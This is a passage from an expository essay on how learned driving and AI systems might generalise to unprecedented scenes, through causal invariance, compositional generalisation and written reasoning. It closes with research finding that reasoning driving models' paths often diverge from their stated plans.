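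IRM rejects the bus stop because its best weight differs between the two training cities. The best weight for a cue is the logarithm of the odds that the cue is right, which for the bus stop is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ in one city and $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ in the other. For the pedestrian it is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ in both. A network that relies on the pedestrian is right 75% of the time in all three cities. But if bus stops had matched braking 90% of the time in both training cities, IRM would have kept them.

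Plain training often does better than these methods on realistic tests. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) give two reasons. The available environments usually don't differ in ways that reveal which features are stable. Even when they do, the stable features may predict poorly in the environment where the model will be used.

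*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) trained classifiers on all but one kind of image and tested them on the remaining kind. With ordinary training, accuracy ranged from 93% when photographs were left out to 38% when sketches were. IRM and two related methods did not consistently improve on this, but a new method that does not assume the same causal structure everywhere raised average accuracy by roughly two to four percentage points on three collections of images.

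### Do causal features work better in new places?

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and politics. For each task, they used existing research to identify the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. For diabetes, these included education and past smoking. A wider group of "arguably causal" features included obesity, which can be both a cause and a result of diabetes. They classified high blood pressure as an effect.

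They trained models on each group of features and tested them on people from a different population. In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate in both populations, allowing for statistical error. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features improved accuracy in the new population in all five tasks that had such effects. IRM and four other causal methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

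In some tasks the causal group was tiny, with only five of 7,491 features for hospital deaths. In seven of the 16 tasks, the models that used only causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome. But the wider groups of features did not beat the full set either.

Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict causal theory. In theory, a predictor based on all the true causes has the smallest worst-case error when other things can change without limit. This doesn't guarantee the best result after a mild change, or when some causes are missing from the data.

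Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the test did not meet the theory's conditions. In the three datasets they examined, many features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between populations, while many others were stable. They attribute this to wrong labels or unmeasured influences. This explains the result, but it also supports the practical conclusion, since careful researchers with access to the medical literature could not pick out stable causes.

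Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation in which causal features win. With a single extra feature $r$, their formula is

$$y = ax + s\,b\,r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature and $s$ is 1 in training but may change in testing. If $b$ is 1 and $x$, $r$ and the noise are independent with variance 1, the expected squared errors are as follows.

| Value of $s$ in testing | Using $x$ only | Using $x$ and $r$ |
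|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| −1 (link reversed) | 2 | 5 |

Leaving out $r$ helps only once its link with $y$ has weakened by more than half. In the formula, $r$ also appears to help produce $y$, so the simulation shows the advantage of using stable features more than the advantage of using causal ones.

Kostin and colleagues likewise conclude that causal knowledge helps most when the change is large. They study a developer who has plenty of data from one place, a little from a new place, and several candidate sets of stable features. If the best candidate beats the others by a margin $\Delta$ in average error, choosing it reliably takes on the order of $1/\Delta$ examples from the new place. When the margin is too small for the number of examples, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the causal knowledge.

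A self-driving car should take effects into account when working out what is going on. The brake lights of the car ahead are an excellent clue because they are an effect of a hazard that may be out of view. The lamp on the car's own dashboard is also an effect, but it becomes useless when the network takes over, because the network's actions now control it. The car can recognise a situation from any clue that stays reliable, but to choose an action it has to predict what the action would change.

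### Finding the variables

All these methods work best with a list of meaningful variables, but a camera supplies only pixels. Causal representation learning tries to turn raw data into variables that fit a causal model. A network that can reconstruct an image from a few numbers may not have found such variables. For example, two numbers that represent the hazard and the lamp contain the same information as their sum and difference, but setting the sum to zero changes both the hazard and the lamp.

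De Haan and colleagues tested such mixing on a task where a car has to get up a hill. With the inputs mixed, their repair's score fell from −137 to −145 when it learned from trial runs, and from −140 to −165 when it queried an expert (higher is better).

A common approach is to look for numbers that vary independently of each other, but hazards and brake lamps vary together in recordings of careful driving. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) points out that even the direction of cause between two known variables is generally impossible to identify without interventions or further assumptions. A simulator can provide interventions by rendering the same junction twice and changing only the colour of the officer's gloves or only the gesture. These pairs of images show the network which parts of the image belong together and which should affect the action.

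### Choosing by predicted consequences

A car with a causal model can plan by listing possible actions, predicting what each would lead to, and picking the one with the best expected result:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[U \mid do(a)\big],$$

where $U$ measures how good the outcome is. The formula has $do(a)$ because the results that followed an action in a log can be misleading.

Suppose a log covers 100,000 moments, of which 1,000 are dangerous. Drivers brake hard in 900 of the dangerous moments and crash in 90 of those. They fail to brake in the other 100 and crash in 50. In the calm moments, they brake hard 100 times, and there are no crashes whether they brake or not. Across the whole log, crashes follow hard braking 9% of the time and not braking 0.05% of the time, so a planner that chose the action less often followed by a crash would learn never to brake hard.

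The remedy is to compare like with like. If $c$ stands for how dangerous the moment is,

$$P(\text{crash} \mid do(a)) = \sum_c P(\text{crash} \mid a, c)\, P(c).$$

This gives 0.01 × 10% = 0.1% for hard braking and 0.01 × 50% = 0.5% for not braking, so hard braking prevents four out of five crashes. The calculation works only if the log records the danger. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, gives the example of airline tickets, where holidays raise both prices and sales. An algorithm without data on holidays may predict that raising prices increases sales. Shao notes that the usual methods for handling such hidden influences need strong assumptions that real data may not satisfy.

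Planning of this kind could handle the two-officer junction. The penalties below are invented for illustration.

| Plan | Ambulance stuck behind | No ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 100 | 0 |
| Roll forward and stop short of the palm | 2 | 2 |
| Drive on past the palm | 200 | 200 |

The car rolls forward if the ambulance is there and stays still if it isn't, even if no driver in the recordings ever faced two officers. If the ambulance's presence is uncertain, the car should roll forward whenever the chance that one is stuck exceeds 2%.

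This comes close to judgement, since the action follows from the interests at stake rather than from a precedent. But someone had to decide that trapping an ambulance is 50 times as bad as moving slightly against one officer's wishes, and the model had to represent the ambulance as something that needs to get past. The experiment comparing braking with carrying on shows that a world model trained on crash videos can support such choices when the danger is familiar.

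### Must a robust agent have learned a causal model?

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, whatever its design or training. They consider local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a set amount. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain.

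The theorem covers almost all decision problems of a certain type. In these problems, someone who knew the agent's goal and its best action after every such change could reconstruct the causal graph and all its probabilities, for every variable that affects how well the agent does. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible result, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. They also proved that, conversely, a good causal model is enough to find good actions after any such change and for any goal defined on the same variables.

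The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a car must choose whether to enter a street that it cannot yet see. Entering is worth 1 if the street is clear and −9 if a child is in the road, and stopping is worth 0. The car knows that, with probability $q$, someone has rolled a ball into the street, and that otherwise someone is keeping children away. If a ball brings a child into the road with probability $p$, entering is worth

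$$q(1-10p) + (1-q) = 1 - 10pq$$

on average. The best choice switches from entering to stopping when $pq = 0.1$. If we raise $q$ gradually and the car switches at $q = 0.25$, its behaviour reveals that $p = 0.4$. A similar test without the ball reveals how often children run out anyway, and the difference between the two is the effect of the ball.

The theorem gives some support to each side of the dispute about precedents. A system that has learned only similarities between scenes, and nothing about causes, must do badly after some changes. But the theorem allows a network to hold the causal information implicitly in its weights. Richens and Everitt mention a network that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and learned to represent the state of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside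 the training data.

The theorem as proved covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classifying an image or predicting a price. It does not cover driving, because a car's actions change what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended, since the restriction mainly simplifies the proof. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that pursue goals over many steps. It also shows that an agent that looks only one step ahead does not need to learn how its actions change the environment.

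The theorem also assumes that the agent does well after every local change to every relevant variable, which is much more than any road test could check. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned a less complete causal model. A robotaxi that drives well in most conditions may therefore have learned much of the causal model but not all of it, and its driving record wouldn't show which parts are missing.

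### When the scene brings new variables

The theorem covers only changes to variables that the model already has. Richens and Everitt state that their results do not cover changes to the set of variables itself. This limit matters for unprecedented situations, which may be hard partly because they involve something relevant that has never come up before.

Whether a scene brings a new variable depends on how the model represents the world. Suppose a car's model has one variable for "the officer's signal", which can be "wave", "palm" or "none". That variable can't represent two officers giving different signals, however accurately the model predicts the effects of each signal. If the model instead has a separate variable for each officer's signal, along with variables for the ambulance and the injured person, the same junction is just an unfamiliar combination of values for existing variables,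 and the car can calculate what each action would do.

A designer cannot define variables in advance for everything that might appear on a road. The model would have to build a new causal graph for each scene, giving every person and vehicle its own variables and reusing what it has learned about others of the same kind.

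## Compositional models: new combinations of familiar parts

A compositional model reuses what it has learned about one officer or ambulance when it encounters another. It represents the parts of a scene separately and works out what they mean together. Compositional generalisation means correctly handling a new combination of familiar parts.

Suppose four aspects of a scene matter, such as the light, the officer's signal, the traffic behind and the road surface, and each can take ten values. The 40 possible values are the parts, and they combine into $10^4 = 10{,}000$ different scenes. How much a car gains by learning the parts depends on how they combine.

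If each part adds a fixed amount to the right output, a developer can start from one scene and change one aspect at a time. The right outputs for those $1 + 4 \times 9 = 37$ scenes are enough to calculate the other 9,963. If every pair of aspects can also interact, each of the six pairs requires $9 \times 9 = 81$ more scenes, for a total of 523. If all four aspects can interact in any way, the developer needs all 10,000 scenes, and learning the parts doesn't reduce that number.

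A model that adds the effects of separate parts goes wrong when those parts interact, as with the officer at the red light. Suppose the model outputs a speed in km/h and the recordings contain only the first four scenes below.

| Scene | Right speed | Speed from adding the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Green light, no officer | 30 | 30 |
| Red light, no officer | 0 | 0 |
| Green light, officer waves | 30 | 30 |
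| Green light, officer raises palm | 0 | 0 |
| Red light, officer waves | 30 | 0 |
| Red light, officer raises palm | 0 | −30 |

In the recordings, a red light lowers the car's speed by 30, an officer's raised palm lowers it by 30, and a wave doesn't change it. If the model adds these effects at a red light, the car stays stopped when the officer waves it through and reverses when he raises his palm. Adding them is wrong because the officer's signal overrides the light.

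A model with the rule "follow the officer if there is one, otherwise the light" gets all six scenes right. With ten kinds of light and nine kinds of officer's signal, it has to learn only 19 meanings to cover 100 combinations, including those with no officer. That is the same number it would need if the effects of light and signal simply added. So a model needs extra cases to learn an interaction only when it doesn't already know the interaction's form.

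### An old argument about networks

Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could not explain this ability. They took it as a sign that the mind builds thoughts from parts according to rules, while a network, in their view, only associates things that have appeared together.

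In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) turned the argument into a test called SCAN. A network has to translate commands such as "jump opposite left and walk thrice" into a sequence of actions. There are 20,910 commands, all built from thirteen words. They tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were then standard for translation.

When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on only 4% of the commands was enough to get about 93% right. But when training covered only commands that take up to 22 actions, the best network got 20.8% of the commands requiring more actions right, and the study's main network succeeded only on those most like its training examples.

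In another test, the training data contained "jump" only on its own, but other verbs in all kinds of command. The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice", which a child would find easy. According to *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), recurrent networks that were perfect on random splits failed this test completely because they generalise in a "fuzzy, similarity-based way". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) relates the failure to the network's representation of "jump", which did not resemble its representations of known verbs. The network had no examples from which to learn that "jump" combines with other words in the same way as "walk".

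Six years later the same researchers largely solved the problem by changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained an ordinary transformer on a stream of small puzzles, each with its own randomly generated grammar. Words changed meaning from one puzzle to the next, so memorising them did not help. The network had to work out what the words meant from a few examples and combine them.

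They then gave 25 people 14 examples in an invented language and asked them to carry out ten new instructions. People gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time. The network did so 82.4% of the time when it sampled its answers, and its most systematic version got everything right when it gave its best answer instead of sampling. The same method brought the error on SCAN's "jump" test below 1%. The network also made human-like mistakes, but this is less impressive because the researchers had deliberately included such mistakes in its training at about the human rate.

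*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a similar result for new pairings of colours and animals. These networks had not seen the particular combinations before, but they had practised combining familiar parts many times. Ordinary driving recordings offer little such practice, because a red light means the same thing in nearly all of them.

### Building the parts in

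Other researchers change the network's design. Object-centred models give each object in a scene its own "slot", a separate list of numbers. If $z_k$ describes object $k$, the output has the form

$$f(z) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1), \dots, \varphi_K(z_K)\big),$$

where each $\varphi_k$ processes one object and $C$ combines the results. Two officers therefore get separate variables, as the two-officer junction requires. Separate slots do not guarantee good use of them, though. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, found little evidence up to then that object-centred methods generalise much better than others.

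Modular networks separate the processing as well, for example with one block for gestures and another for lights. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes controlled tests in which such a network needs the same number of training examples as the inputs get larger, provided that its modules match the structure of the task. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which trained more than 5,000 vision models, also reports a significant improvement from a design that favours composition. The right modules are hard to find, because a network that has to divide up the work itself during training often doesn't divide it as the designer hoped.

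In program synthesis, a system writes a short program out of known operations and then runs it. For the officer, this could be a function that finds people directing traffic, another that reads a gesture, and an "if" statement that lets the gesture override the light. The program works for any combination of inputs as long as its functions do. The hard part is searching for the right program, since 20 operations in sequences of five allow 3.2 million programs. Language models that write code narrow the search a great deal. A program is also rigid, so if the first function misses an officer in plain clothes, the later steps can't correct the mistake.

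### Solving subtasks in isolation

A language model can also split a problem into subproblems while working on it. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, it writes all its intermediate steps into one text and can look back at any of them. A recursive language model opens a fresh text for each subproblem, solves it there without access to the rest, and returns only the answer.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, examine what this isolation does to learning. They assume a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its training data. If that rule takes $k$ bits to describe and the learner has $n$ examples, then with probability $1-\delta$ its error on new examples from the same source is at most

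$$\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For example, with a 1,000-bit rule and 100,000 examples, the error is below 1% with 99% confidence. Chain-of-thought can imitate the recursive rule with a constant-factor increase in $k$, so the isolation brings little advantage on familiar kinds of problems.

On unfamiliar problems, it matters a lot whether the model is given the full text or only the current subproblem, because the full text may contain a shortcut. For example, an earlier intermediate value might equal the final answer throughout training, and copying that value is a shorter rule than doing the calculation. Suppose the learner adopts a rule that is shorter than any rule that fits the data using only the current subproblem. Yang and colleagues prove that it must then answer at least one subproblem from its own training differently when that subproblem is presented alone. A recursive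 model can't learn such a shortcut because its input never includes the earlier value.

They tested this on small transformers that evaluate nested expressions, such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Both kinds of model trained on the same calculations and performed almost perfectly on new ones of lengths seen in training.

| Length of the calculation, relative to the longest in training | Recursive | Chain-of-thought |
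|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

A guessed digit would be right about 10% of the time. In a separate experiment, the researchers added a copying shortcut to the training data and then made it stop working. The chain-of-thought model still copied in 92.7% of cases and got 7% right, while the recursive model got 87.3% right.

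These were small models on a task that divides cleanly, and the training data marked the divisions. Driving is harder to divide. If a car's system considers a red light in isolation, the correct answer is "stop", and only a further step that takes the officer into account can overrule it. The guarantee also covers only subproblems that appeared in training. Still, the results are a good reason to hide irrelevant parts of a scene from a model while it interprets a gesture.

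### When composition is certain to work

Wiedemer and colleagues looked for conditions under which success on some combinations guarantees success on all of them. Their theorem assumes that the model uses the correct combining function $C$ and that its training data include every value of every part. The data must also contain each part in enough different combinations to reveal what that part contributes. Finally, the theorem assumes smooth functions and a perfect fit to the training data.

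They illustrated this with pictures of two coloured shapes, one of which can hide the other. The networks received each shape's position, size and colour and had to draw the picture. In training, one shape stayed at or near a standard setting while the other varied, much like the 37 scenes above. An ordinary network and one with the structure of the formula both drew pictures like these well. Over all combinations, the structured network still explained 95% of the variation between pictures, but the ordinary one did worse than if it had always drawn the average picture.

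The structured network failed in two cases where the conditions were not met. When the researchers left a range of positions out of training, it made errors at exactly those positions. When they kept the two shapes so close together that some of the rear one was always hidden, the share of variation it explained fell to 59%. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a version that broke one of them worked even better. Most importantly, the network did not have to learn how the shapes combine, because the researchers had built in the rule that one covers the other.

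### What a similarity-based learner can combine

A network without built-in structure has to handle new combinations by their similarity to its training examples. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied the limits of this approach in kernel models, which compare inputs by similarity. They assumed that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share, and proved that on a new input such a model can only add up values for the parts and combinations of parts that appeared in training.

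This is less restrictive than adding single parts. In one of their tasks, a context determines which of two features counts, which fits the junction well. If a person stands there gesturing, the gesture determines what to do when the person is an officer, and the light does when the person is a bystander.

| Gesture and light | Right action if officer | Right action if bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Palm, red | Stop | Stop |
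| Palm, green | Stop | Go |
| Wave, green | Go | Go |
| Wave, red (absent from training) | Go | Stop |

A model can solve this by associating "officer and wave" with "go" and "bystander and red" with "stop", since both pairs occur in the training cases. But a simpler shortcut, "stop for officers, go for bystanders", is right in four of the six training cases and wrong in both new ones. Depending on details of their design, kernel models either learned the rule and scored 100% on the new cases or used the shortcut and scored zero. Deep networks that did an equivalent task with photographs scored below chance.

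The remedy was more varied training data. In the experiments each feature had six values, so the missing row represented nine combinations in each context. When training included five of the nine, the shortcut gave the right answer only 9 times in 16, and the networks did better than chance. A developer needs to record some kinds of officer waving at some kinds of red light, but not every combination.

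A kernel model that had learned every training sum exactly gave only two thirds of the correct value for new sums. Part of each training answer came from what the model had learned about that specific pair of numbers, and this part was missing for new pairs. Deep networks showed the same shrinkage.

These models cannot handle some relations, including whether two things belong to the same class. Suppose a model scores how well two officers' signals agree. For a new combination of familiar signals, its score is a value $a$ for one officer's signal plus a value $b$ for the other's. Two waves should score higher than a wave and a palm, so $b(\text{wave})$ must exceed $b(\text{palm})$. Two palms should score higher than a palm and a wave, so $b(\text{palm})$ must exceed $b(\text{wave})$. No values satisfy both conditions, so a pure similarity learner of this kind couldn't detect a new disagreement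 between officers, let alone resolve it. Lippl and Stachenfeld expect that other ways of learning can overcome this limit.

### Whether scale is enough

*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) found that plain networks learned to combine parts without having the parts built in, once the networks and the number of training tasks were large enough. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. In one family of tasks with 16 parts, networks explained at least 95% of the variation on new combinations, whether they received the task as a list of parts, as a sentence or as a few examples.

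Coverage mattered as much as size. The networks failed if a part never appeared in training, and did noticeably worse if a few parts were rare. They also failed if one group of parts never appeared together with the others. That could easily happen in driving data if officers direct traffic only at junctions where the lights are out. The recordings would then contain officers and working lights, but no evidence of how the two combine.

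Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested the effect of more varied combinations separately from the effect of more pictures. Their networks had to name two properties of an object, such as its shape and colour. When the networks trained on four times as many pictures of the same combinations, their accuracy was still 60 to 80 percentage points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. When training included more than three quarters of the combinations, most of the networks exceeded 90% accuracy on the rest. This agrees with the findings of Redhardt and colleagues, whose larger datasets contained more distinct tasks.

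Uselis and colleagues also proved that two combinations per value are enough if a model represents an object as exactly the sum of a shape vector and a colour vector. For ten shapes and ten colours, that is 20 of the 100 possible combinations. The representations in two large pretrained vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, were close to such sums for some properties but not for others.

The most recent study also gives the strongest grounds for scepticism. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (November 2026), Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues trained transformers to apply a chain of simple functions, such as "sort" and "keep only the vowels", to a string of letters. Some models trained only on final answers, and others also trained on every intermediate result. The models trained only on final answers sometimes scored close to 100% on new chains, because the training data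 already contained other chains with the same overall effect. When the researchers used functions for which different chains never have the same effect, these models scored exactly zero on new chains, even chains of two functions. The models trained on intermediate results stayed near 100%, although they did worse when functions appeared in positions that were rare for them in training.

Redhardt's networks probably succeeded where these failed because their tasks combine parts differently. Redhardt's tasks blend their parts side by side, so the output contains information about each part. In a chain of arbitrary functions, the final answer reveals almost nothing about what each function did. Larger models may still do better, but the evidence here comes from small ones. *COGITAO* (2025) reports no gain on visual puzzles between one million and 25 million weights, a range far too low to show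 what much larger models can do.

Imitation learning is uncomfortably close to training on final answers, because recordings leave out the driver's reasoning.

### New pictures from old patches

Matching to past examples can produce something new if it is done part by part. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli showed this for image-generating diffusion models in *An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (2024). Like the diffusion policies for robots, these models remove noise step by step. A model that removed noise in the way that best fits its training pictures would reproduce one of those pictures every time. Kamb and Ganguli wanted to know why real models produce new pictures instead.

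Kamb and Ganguli traced the novelty to two limits of convolutional networks. Such a network adjusts each pixel using only a small patch around it, and treats patches the same way wherever they are in the picture. Under these limits, the best it can do is compare each noisy patch with patches from anywhere in the training pictures and move it towards the most similar ones. This is the kernel-weighted average applied to patches, and it produces a mosaic of pieces from the training pictures. If each quarter of a new picture could come from any of 100 training pictures, there would be 100 million possible combinations. Kamb and Ganguli computed these mosaics directly from the training pictures and closely predicted the individual images that trained networks made from the same noise. The match was weaker for networks that can also relate distant parts of a picture.

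This makes case-based generalisation harder to distinguish from the alternatives. Each patch depends on a few similar examples, as the definition requires, but nobody had recorded the whole. A driving policy might combine familiar responses in the same way, rolling forward as drivers did with an ambulance behind them and then stopping as drivers did for a raised palm. That would be the right manoeuvre at the two-officer junction.

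A good result would also depend partly on luck, because parts that fit their neighbours may not make sense as a whole. This is how image models end up drawing hands with six fingers. Similarly, each second of a manoeuvre can look like good driving even if the manoeuvre leaves the car across the tram tracks.

### Thin evidence from driving

There is little direct evidence from driving. The swapped objects in Fail2Drive tested new parts more than new combinations of old ones, with mixed results. ROSE-Drive's gains on a separate benchmark suggest that reusable skills help, but the system also relied on an image-and-text model to choose among them. Redhardt and colleagues repeated their findings with policies that pursue new mixtures of goals, but in a grid world, which is very different from driving.

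A developer could easily run a sharper test in a simulator by keeping plenty of officers and red lights in the training data, removing every scene in which an officer waves cars through a red light, and testing the model on the removed scenes. If the model failed, the developer could add a few of them back to the training data, with different officers and junctions, to see how much variety it needs.

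### Unknown parts and conflicting parts

No method of combining parts helps with a part that was absent from the model's training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much exposure is enough. They trained small language models on arithmetic stories in one setting, such as a zoo, and added a varying share of very simple stories in another, such as a school. Then they used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions, on problems from both settings. The models did not learn to solve school problems when school stories made up 0% or 0.1% of the earlier training, but with 1% they solved even those that took 20 steps.

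A little exposure to a new part therefore helps a lot, and some new parts are made of smaller familiar ones. A self-driving car that has never recorded an elephant can still represent it as something large, solid and moving. But the meaning of a hand signal used only by one country's police can't be worked out from the positions of the fingers and elbows.

The other gap is deciding which part should prevail. Wiedemer's theorem takes the combining function as given. Dutch law supplies that function for an officer and a traffic light. If two officers disagree, a model could interpret each gesture correctly and still have no function that turns "go" and "stop" into an action. It might learn one from recordings of other conflicts, such as an ambulance behind a car at a red light, if they had enough in common with the junction. Even where the law is clear and the parts are familiar, a system can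 give priority to the wrong part, as Waymo's trouble with school buses showed.

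## Reasoning in words before acting

A model that can interpret both officers' gestures but has no rule for choosing between them might still reason its way to a decision. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. At the junction, such a model could write down what each officer seems to want, list the car's options and check each one against both aims. Each step is familiar from training, but the conclusion may not appear anywhere in the training data.

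Writing out steps helps because a network does only a fixed amount of arithmetic for each piece of text it produces. Each step becomes part of its input, so it can store intermediate results, compare options and go back when something doesn't fit. The models that wrote out an addition program line by line used their own text this way, but a person had supplied the program. Developers now also let a model make many attempts at a problem and reinforce the steps that led to right answers, so the steps don't have to be copied from a person. This training doesn't guarantee that the steps are sound, or that the final answer depends on them.

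### New puzzles and new proofs

The clearest evidence that learned systems can go beyond close precedents comes from ARC-AGI-3, rather than from driving. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments without instructions. Players must discover the rules and goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Practice on similar puzzles may explain part of the rise, but each environment has its own rules, so practice would mostly teach a model how to discover rules and give it few answers to copy.

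Mathematics provides even stronger evidence. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that improving even slightly on the standard approximations is intractable for many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by Scott Aaronson, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. In December, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by building a counterexample.

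A system that could only copy its most similar training example would have had nothing to copy here. The sceptic's opening premise, that a learned system acts this way, is therefore false of learned systems in general, though it may still be true of a particular driving network.

### Time, checking and second attempts

A model can fail many times at a mathematical proof and still succeed. Suppose it finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts and a program can recognise a valid proof. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. A car with the same 1% chance of finding the right move usually gets one attempt, and no program can certify the move in advance. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to driving because the player has to act without knowing the rules, but the environment waits for each move and a bad move only lowers the score.

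Time is also short on the road. A car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres during ten seconds of reasoning. But some of the strangest scenes are slow. At the two-officer junction the car is already stopped, so its system could reason for several seconds or send the scene to a larger model in a data centre.

A world model or causal model could partly replace the missing checker by predicting each option's outcomes. Someone would still have to decide how much each outcome matters, which no proof checker can determine.

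### From images to an explanation to a path

A vision-language-action model takes in images and text, can write out its reasoning, and outputs movements. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes one for driving. The system feeds pictures from several cameras and the car's recent motion to a language model. This model writes a "Chain of Causation", a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes, such as moving left because a stopped truck blocks the right side. Another network, the action expert, then refines random numbers into a path of 64 points covering about six seconds, much as the robots' diffusion policies do.

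NVIDIA built new training data for the explanations. In older collections, many explanations gave vague advice to be cautious or irrelevant reasons such as sunny weather, and some relied on events that happened later in the video. The model first learned to imitate the new explanations and the recorded paths. Reinforcement learning then rewarded reasoning that a larger model judged to be good, good paths, and agreement between the reasoning and the path.

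In NVIDIA's own tests, the system planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. On a real car, it took 99 milliseconds from input to path, during which a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres. In that time the system can write about a sentence of reasoning, far less than a model writes when it searches for a proof. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) examines ways to further reduce the time spent on both reasoning and generating the path.

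That study also describes the reasoning as correctly reflected in the path. The design doesn't ensure this. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, the action expert reads the language model's internal record of everything it has processed, including the images and the car's past motion as well as the explanation. If $x$ is the scene, $c$ the explanation and $a$ the path, the model draws

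$$c \sim p(c \mid x), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid c, x).$$

Since the path can depend directly on $x$, training may produce an action expert that ignores $c$. A reward for agreement doesn't rule this out, because a model can earn it by writing explanations that fit the path it would have taken anyway.

### Words and movements in 1,000 rare scenes

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' actions match their written reasoning. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, first appeared in March 2026 and contains 1,000 nine-second scenes from south-west Germany, 400 of them reserved for testing. The scenes include road closures, accidents, construction zones and bad weather.

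The test is open-loop, but it compares a planned path with several reference paths, not just the human driver's. A path like the expert's scores 10 points, the same manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction scores 4. A path that leaves the road scores 1, and one that crashes scores 0. A path that matches no reference scores 3.5. Jerky or winding paths lose up to 2 points.

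Three driving models that do not reason in words scored between 2.74 and 3.52, with UniAD at 3.29. The table shows the four reasoning models built for driving.

| Model | Score | Score with reasoning removed | Scenes where it carried out all its stated actions | Disagreements in which the words did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 29% | 86% |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 39% | 80% |
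| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 16% | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 14% | 38% |

The reasoning models, except AutoVLA, did better than the others. Even so, Alpamayo 2's median score was 3.5, the score for a path that matches none of the references.

The reasoning itself doesn't seem to have caused the improvement. When Wagner and colleagues hid the written reasoning from the action expert, the part of each Alpamayo model that generates the path, the scores rose slightly, by amounts close to the variation between runs. NVIDIA's 12% gain is compatible with this result because NVIDIA compared its model with one trained without explanations. Learning to write explanations may have improved how the network represents images, which would improve the path even if the action expert never used the explanations.

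The researchers used a small language model to classify what each explanation said about steering and acceleration in the next three seconds and in the two seconds after that. They then compared these four actions with the planned path. Across ten driving, robotics and general-purpose models, all four matched in 3% to 50% of scenes. Requiring all four to match is a strict standard. Alpamayo 2 carried out 56% of its stated actions, which would produce a full match in only about 10% of scenes if matches were independent. Still, the explanations and paths did disagree, and they continued to disagree when general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese.

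The researchers also turned the stated actions into a path, using simple equations for how a car moves. For eight of the ten models, this path scored better on average than the one the model produced itself. Wagner and colleagues describe the problem as good planning followed by poor decoding of the plan into a path.

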